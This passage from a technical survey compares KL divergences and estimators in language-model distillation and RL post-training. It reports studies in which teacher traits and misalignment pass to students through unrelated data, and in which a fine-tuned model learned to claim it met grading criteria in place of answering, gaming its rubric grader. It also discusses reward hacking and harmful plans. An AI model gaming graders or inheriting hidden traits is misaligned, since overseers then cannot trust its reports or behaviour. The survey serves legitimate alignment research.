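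Besides having low entropy, the student whose score fell had almost stopped ending its answers, and reinforcement learning cut responses off at 4,096 tokens. Zhao and colleagues fixed the unfinished answers without changing the divergence. They began with short responses and lengthened them only while entropy stayed above a threshold. With reverse KL on student text, this raised the MATH500 score before reinforcement learning from 47.4% to 61.4% and cut the average length from 8,189 tokens to 1,049. Switching to forward KL had changed the score by one point.

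Mixing the two divergences also helped. A loss made mostly of forward KL kept nearly all of reverse KL's accuracy, with stable entropy and length, but an even mixture still produced overlong answers. Jin and colleagues instead use reverse KL on every token and add forward KL on tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. With eight tries per problem, a student with 0.6 billion parameters solved 1.4 percentage points more problems than it did with ordinary on-policy distillation, and one with 4 billion solved 5.1 points more.

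Other experiments on later reinforcement learning mostly favour forward KL, with exceptions. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports that forward KL on student text gave a stronger starting point, even though the students it compared had solved similar shares of problems before reinforcement learning. In the puzzle experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly under reinforcement learning and then collapsed. But one of the two kinds of student that tied for the best final result had learned from teacher text with reverse KL at the higher rate.

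*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies questions whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as requests for health advice. A language model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of points the answer should cover. Only the teacher sees the rubric during distillation. On a set of science questions, with one run of each divergence, forward KL gave higher scores than reverse KL at most checkpoints and higher entropy at all of them.

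This comparison is weaker than it looks. For reverse KL, Wang and colleagues drew a token from the student and differentiated the estimate

T(v)/S(v) − 1 − log( T(v)/S(v) ).

Its average value is the reverse KL. But differentiating it with the drawn token held fixed gives −(T(v)/S(v)) ∇log S(v) + ∇log S(v), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the student's parameters. When this is averaged over tokens drawn from the student, the second term vanishes and the first becomes −Σ T(v) ∇log S(v), which is the gradient of forward KL. The experiment therefore seems to have compared forward KL calculated over the teacher's 256 most likely tokens with a much noisier estimate of forward KL.

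### Rewards of only +1 or −1

Reverse KL on student text works like reinforcement learning in which each token gets a reward of log(T(v)/S(v)). Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, kept only the sign of this reward, so a token gets +1 if the teacher gives it more probability than the student does, and −1 if the teacher gives it less. The table shows average scores in percent for seven pairs of students and teachers.

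| Student | Task | Before | Reverse KL | Sign only | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Maths | 41.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Maths | 17.3 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths | 11.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 42.0 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Maths | 48.1 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 51.5 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 60.9 |
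| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Code | 41.6 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 |

The sign did slightly worse on three pairs and slightly better on four. Lin and colleagues think this is because on-policy training keeps returning to similar situations, so an update doesn't need to be the right size. If the student's probability is still below the teacher's the next time, another update raises it again, and once it overshoots, the sign flips.

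Most tokens did not matter. In the Qwen3-4B maths pair, the teacher's and student's probabilities for the chosen token were within a factor of 2.2 of each other more than 90% of the time. Rewarding only the tokens to which the teacher gave more than 2.2 times the student's probability, under 1.5% of the total, led to a score of 64.5%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that distillation may not need KL. It still minimizes a divergence, though. The average update under their reward r is

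Σ S(v) r(v) ∇log S(v) = Σ r(v) ∇S(v) = −∇ Σ |S(v) − T(v)|,

and the last sum is twice the total variation. Their experiment is in effect a test of total variation against reverse KL at the level of single tokens, and total variation did as well.

This doesn't show that every divergence would. Under both of these divergences, a token's effect on the student is proportional to S(v), so both nearly ignore tokens that the student almost never writes. Forward KL doesn't ignore them, but the table has no forward KL column. The scores are also averages over single answers, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of variety.

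There is less evidence on the other divergences. Swift and Psounis tried several mixtures in the Jensen-Shannon family and got the best results from one that gave the teacher three-quarters of the weight. Their full method averaged 43.6% on nine benchmarks, against 42.3% for ordinary forward KL, but it also trained the student to match the teacher's internal activations. None of these experiments tested a Wasserstein distance.

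### Which habits pass to the student

In "subliminal learning", a student model picks up a teacher's trait from training data that has no visible connection with that trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal, such as bears. Each student then continued passages of ordinary text, and the researchers discarded any text that mentioned the animal. The teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, which the student matched using reverse KL. The students still developed a stronger preference for the animal than students whose teachers had no such preference.

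The preference still passed to the student when Tang and colleagues changed the divergence to forward KL on the student's text, and when they trained students directly on number sequences that a teacher had written. Part of the signal is in the teacher's probabilities for animal words, which go up even where such words would be out of place. Removing those words from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but didn't end it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment also spread from teacher to student, even when the teacher only scored tokens that the student had chosen.

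One habit did depend on the divergence. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a student that answered in English. In three of the four combinations, the student switched to Spanish almost completely. In the fourth, reverse KL on the student's own text, it mostly kept to English. Their explanation is that once a response has begun in English, even this teacher gives high probability to more English, so the student can keep reverse KL low by continuing in English without covering the Spanish alternatives.

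The gradients may explain why the student learned the preference for bears but not the habit of answering in Spanish. A preference shifts the probabilities of many words that the student already uses, and reverse KL transmits such shifts well. The student almost never answers in Spanish, so reverse KL gives almost no gradient toward doing so. If so, reverse KL on student text offers some protection against a teacher's conspicuous bad habits but little against subtle ones. It would also be a poor way to teach refusal of dangerous requests to a student that never refuses them, as in the "Sorry" example, though these experiments didn't test refusals.

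For some habits, the choice of training text may matter more than the choice of divergence. Wang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning on complete answers by a teacher that had been trying to maximize its rubric score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of the fine-tuned student's answers to science questions made claims about themselves, such as that they met the criteria, often in place of the content itself, compared with 1.7% of the on-policy student's. When a grader ignored such claims, the fine-tuned student's score fell from 0.83 to 0.40, while the on-policy student's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of forward KL, so both students were trained with the same direction of KL, and the difference must come from who wrote the text or from learning single tokens instead of whole distributions.

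### When the choice matters

The direction of KL makes little difference when a student starts close to its teacher and can match it. Several of the pairs that Lin and colleagues used were like this, because the teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning. The direction starts to matter when the student is too small to match the teacher or starts far from it. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) argues that reverse KL becomes unstable when the student starts far from the teacher, and compares a teacher from the student's own model family with one from another family.

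Bringing the student closer to the teacher first can sometimes remove the difference between forward and reverse KL. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) reports that forward KL did better than reverse KL when useful guidance from the teacher was limited to the first few tokens of a response. It suggests that supervised fine-tuning beforehand may let the student learn well with either direction.

Even when a student is close to its teacher on average, however, forward and reverse KL can train it differently if the ratio of the two models' probabilities is far from 1 for rare tokens. Suppose the student commits the harmful act from the earlier example with probability 0.01 and the teacher with probability 0.0001. Both KLs are below 0.04 nats, yet reverse KL pushes the act's score down 4.6 times as hard as forward KL does. If the two probabilities are swapped, forward KL pushes the student's score up about 21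 times as hard as reverse KL does. Reverse KL is therefore better at removing a rare behaviour that the teacher lacks, while forward KL is better at passing on a rare behaviour that the teacher has, including a harmful one.

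## How KL is used and measured in actual training

The experiments in the last two sections test which divergence works best. Developers of large models first have to decide whether to penalize divergence from a reference model at all, and by 2026 they disagreed about this.

### Who still uses the penalty

Most public training recipes come from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally publish the training objectives of their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies use a KL penalty, how strong it is or which reference model it uses.

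Reports on three Chinese open-weight models, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), show how much the use of KL varies. The table also includes two recipes for agents, one from *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) and TMax, which Lambert helped develop.

| Recipe | Penalty weight β | Reference | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject | A reference model | A weak penalty, or none, can work better for maths |
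| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | 0 | None | "to accelerate RL improvement" |
| *Kimi K2.5* | A squared log-ratio instead of KL | The policy that wrote the current batch | Limits drift within each update |
| TMax | 0 | None | A small penalty made collapses milder but lowered reward |
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | 0.0001 | The base model, fixed | Training without a penalty became unstable |

Lambert describes Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. K2.5 has no fixed reference, but its objective subtracts a multiple of (log(P/L))² for each token, where P is the policy being trained and L is the policy that generated the batch. Half of that square is a standard estimate of KL, so the term works much like a KL penalty towards L. It limits how far the policy moves in each step, but not how far it moves over the whole of training.

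GLM-5 dropped the KL penalty but used KL at the end of training to restore earlier skills, which training on one skill after another can erode. The last stage was on-policy distillation, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. Each token's reward was log(teacher/student), as in ordinary reverse KL distillation.

Lambert attributes the move away from fixed references partly to agents that use tools. Their tasks can take more than 20 turns, and the model may be updated in the middle of a task. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. As a result, the training data comes from a policy noticeably different from the one being trained. In TMax, this mismatch caused no instability below 5 turns but growing instability above 10.

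The usual remedy is to ignore some tokens when updating the model. GLM-5's training skips any token whose probabilities under the two pieces of software differ by more than a factor of 2. DPPO instead uses total variation to decide which tokens to skip. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10 but the total variation is only 0.0009, so DPPO reacts less to rare tokens than a limit on ratios would. These filters keep learning stable but don't keep the model close to any trusted behaviour.

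Some agent developers still find it useful to penalize KL from a fixed reference model. *Explore More, Drift Less* trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate apps. Without the KL penalty, the model's gradients grew to about 10,000 times the size of those in the other runs. All the variants scored above 0.93 on their training tasks, so the penalty affected what else the model learned, although each variant was run only once. *GUI-Libra* (2026) compared a β of 0.005 with no penalty for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Removing the penalty made the agents' choices less varied and made their scores on recorded steps a worse predictor of success on live tasks.

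Penalties this weak offer little protection against a faulty reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response up to exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. This limit is about 500 million at a β of 0.05, the setting Lambert reports for the public training code open-instruct, and e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at a β of 0.0001.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) cites ProRL and earlier DeepSeek training as examples and explains why a fixed reference can slow learning.

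In one constructed problem, the base model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, yet ordinary policy-gradient training drives that response's probability almost to zero before it recovers, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. Because a response's score rises in proportion to its current probability, a common, fairly good response can grow faster than a rarer, better one and crowd it out, even while the average reward rises. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because any penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final policy is also too weak to stop the crowding out. Resetting the reference model to the current model between stages allows a strong penalty at each stage while still letting the model move far from the base model overall.

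Resetting the reference weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that i rounds with weight β have the same ideal result as one round with weight β/i towards the first reference. In the earlier example of a faulty reward, ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore raise the harmful act's probability to 0.69, the same as one round at β = 0.1. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference worked better than lowering β, which the paper attributes to resets keeping the gradients small during training.

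### Three estimates of KL

John Schulman described three common ways to estimate reverse KL from sampled tokens in 2020. For a sampled token with probability P under the trained model and Q under the reference, they are

k1 = log(P/Q),

k2 = ½ (log(P/Q))²,

k3 = Q/P − 1 + log(P/Q).

Take the harmful act again, with probability 0.01 under the trained model and 0.0001 under the reference. The true reverse KL is 0.036 nats.

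| Estimate | If the act occurs | If it doesn't | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 4.61 | −0.00995 | 0.036 | 0.46 |
| k2 | 10.6 | 0.00005 | 0.106 | 1.06 |
| k3 | 3.62 | 0.00005 | 0.036 | 0.36 |

The k1 and k3 estimators of KL are both correct on average, but many developers prefer k3 because it varies less and is never negative. The k2 estimator is nearly correct when the distributions are close, but in this example it averages three times the true KL. A batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of missing the rare act, in which case k1 gives −0.01 and k3 gives almost zero.

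### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the KL, and an estimate that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient. The average is the sum over tokens of P × k, where P is the model's probability of sampling a token and k is the estimate for that token. Changing the model changes both. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in k. Subtracting the estimate from the reward treats k as fixed and captures only the change in P.

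For k1, the first part averages to zero, so k1 works in the reward but does nothing useful in the loss. Yao and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the correct gradient if the samples come from the current model, even though k2 gives the wrong value for the KL. k3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL, as in the rubric experiment in the previous section, while k3 in the reward gives the gradient of reverse KL minus forward KL.

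The next table shows how hard each version pushes the harmful act's score, per unit of β. A negative number makes the act rarer.

| Estimate and place | What it minimizes, on average | Model 0.01, reference 0.0001 | Model 0.0001, reference 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | −0.046 | +0.0005 |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL | −0.046 | +0.0005 |
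| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.036 | −0.0094 |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | −0.0099 | +0.0099 |

With k3 in the reward, the last column has the wrong sign. The model already commits the act 100 times less often than the reference, and the penalty makes it rarer still. If the act were instead the use of a helpful word, the penalty would train the model to stop using it.

GRPO normally puts the k3 estimator in the loss. A GRPO run labelled "reverse KL" may therefore be minimizing forward KL, token by token, on the model's own text. Any comparison of the two directions needs to include how the code computes the penalty.

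*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) measured the effects by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 maths problems. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, probably because it adds noise without any useful signal. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward scored higher. The table gives the Qwen model's accuracy in percent.

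| Version | MATH500 | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, β = 0.05 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| k3 in the loss, β = 0.05 | 61.3 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 52.5 |
| k1 in the reward, β = 0.1 | 61.4 | 41.9 | 35.3 | 51.7 |
| k3 in the loss, β = 0.1 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 28.6 | 42.5 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use unbiased gradients by default. But the second and third rows are almost the same, so for this model, halving β made up for the biased gradient. Much of the gap might exist because k3 in the loss is a stronger penalty at the same β. For Llama, halving β closed the gap on the science tests but not on MATH500.

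Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss captures both parts of the gradient. In the first column of the table of pushes, these parts are −0.036 and −0.0099, which add up to the correct −0.046. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, the Qwen model scored 59% on biology with k3 in both places, compared with 44% with k3 in the loss alone.

DeepSeek fixed the same problem by multiplying k3 by P/L, where L is the policy that generated the text. When the two policies are equal, the ratio is 1 and the value doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio supplies the missing part of the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the uncorrected version gives huge weight to sampled tokens that the model now considers much less likely than the reference does. In the last column of the table, a single sample of the act would get a weight of 100.

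The problem is worse when a method compares whole responses instead of tokens. If the reference gives a response 50 nats more log-probability than the model does, k3 is about 5 × 10²¹, while k2 is 1,250. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training on Sudoku puzzles was stable with k2 but not with k3.

Distillation can compute KL at each position without sampling, because both models' full next-token distributions are available. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers calculate KL over the entire vocabulary because single-token estimates made the gradients noisy and training unstable. This takes much more memory and requires special software.

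### Using KL to predict forgetting

Developers also watch KL during runs that don't penalize it. Lambert says a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. KL may also indicate how much a model has forgotten.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty) under dozens of settings. They then tested the models on skills the training hadn't covered. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

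To find out why, they built a small version of the problem. They first trained a network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Then they trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, where 1 means all of it.

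| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The study measured every change in outputs on the new task, so a developer can use forward KL this way without data from the old tasks. Forward KL did only slightly better than reverse KL, and that comparison comes from one small network. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation. The study didn't test Jensen-Shannon, chi-squared or Wasserstein.

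A further test suggests that distance from the starting model matters more for forgetting than the training method does. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on the fully correct labels that were closest in KL to its original outputs. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally stays closer to the starting model because it learns from the model's own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the new data, which may be far from the original model.

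Their theory uses the other direction, reverse KL. They prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under conditions that real networks may not meet, policy-gradient training ends at the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. This policy is the filtered model that Dymetman described, if the model being trained can represent it. But Dymetman's toy runs often collapsed onto a few answers, so actual training may not reach it.

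### A few decisive tokens

The total KL doesn't show where in an answer a model has changed. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained versions' answers to AIME problems. The next-token distributions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. The changes were largest near the start of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

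They then generated answers with one model, but took the token from the other wherever the two disagreed strongly. When the original model generated the answers, fewer than 40 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL version, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from about 8% to 25%. When the SimpleRL version generated them, fewer than 30 tokens from the original model brought accuracy back down to 8%. Most of those tokens looked reasonable in context. The DAPO version was much more accurate, and reproducing or erasing its gains required swapping more tokens.

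An average KL would hide this. Over a thousand tokens, 20 decisive changes of 1 nat each average 0.02 nats per token, the same as the earlier change of style. Averaging over prompts can hide even more. If training makes a model comply with one kind of dangerous request that it used to refuse, and this adds 10 nats of KL on those requests, the average rises by only 0.001 nats when they make up one in 10,000 prompts. Developers can look at the largest shifts as well as the average, and test rare prompts separately.

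Meng and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence, partly because it works when only the most likely tokens are available. But rare outcomes barely affect it, as earlier examples showed, and the harmful act's hundredfold increase would fall in their low-divergence group. They also usually dropped the least likely tokens before comparing the models, so a position can look unchanged even though a rare token there has become much more common.

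### Does staying close keep models safe?

In the 2010s, reinforcement learning agents that learned games from scratch often found bizarre ways to score points. Some people think language models do this less because they start from human text and stay near it. Training mostly shifts probability between things a model already does, and methods such as PPO limit how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. If an agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list never considers turning patients away, training can't reward that behavior.

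The studies above give this argument some support. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning keeps the model fairly close to the starting model even without a KL penalty, and Meng and colleagues found that it mostly re-ranks tokens that were already likely under the starting model.

The main reply is that KL may restrain a model's wording more than its plans, as suggested earlier. The token swaps make this more plausible. If fewer than 40 ordinary-looking tokens can separate a model that solves a problem from one that doesn't, a similar number might separate an honest plan from a dishonest one, though this extrapolates from an experiment that covered only maths. Human text also contains many descriptions of cheating, so a plan can be harmful without being unusual for the base model. And similar actions can have very different outcomes, as with the drifting insulin policy.

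The recipes weaken the case for the explicit penalty in particular. GLM-5's reasoning stage, Kimi K2.5 and TMax had no penalty towards a fixed model, so if those models stayed close to human behaviour, it must be for other reasons, probably pretraining and learning from their own samples. Neither limits how far a model can move from its starting point, so with enough training it could move a long way, and nothing in the objective would pull it back. *GLM-5* still lists reward hacking as a weakness of one kind of learned reward model.

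Lambert argues that the KL penalty matters less now because automatic checks are much harder to exploit than learned rewards. That is a good reason to drop the penalty for maths problems with known answers, but a weaker one for agents working on open-ended tasks, where a check may cover only part of what people want. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same agent at several penalty strengths and counting how often it chose a harmful plan.
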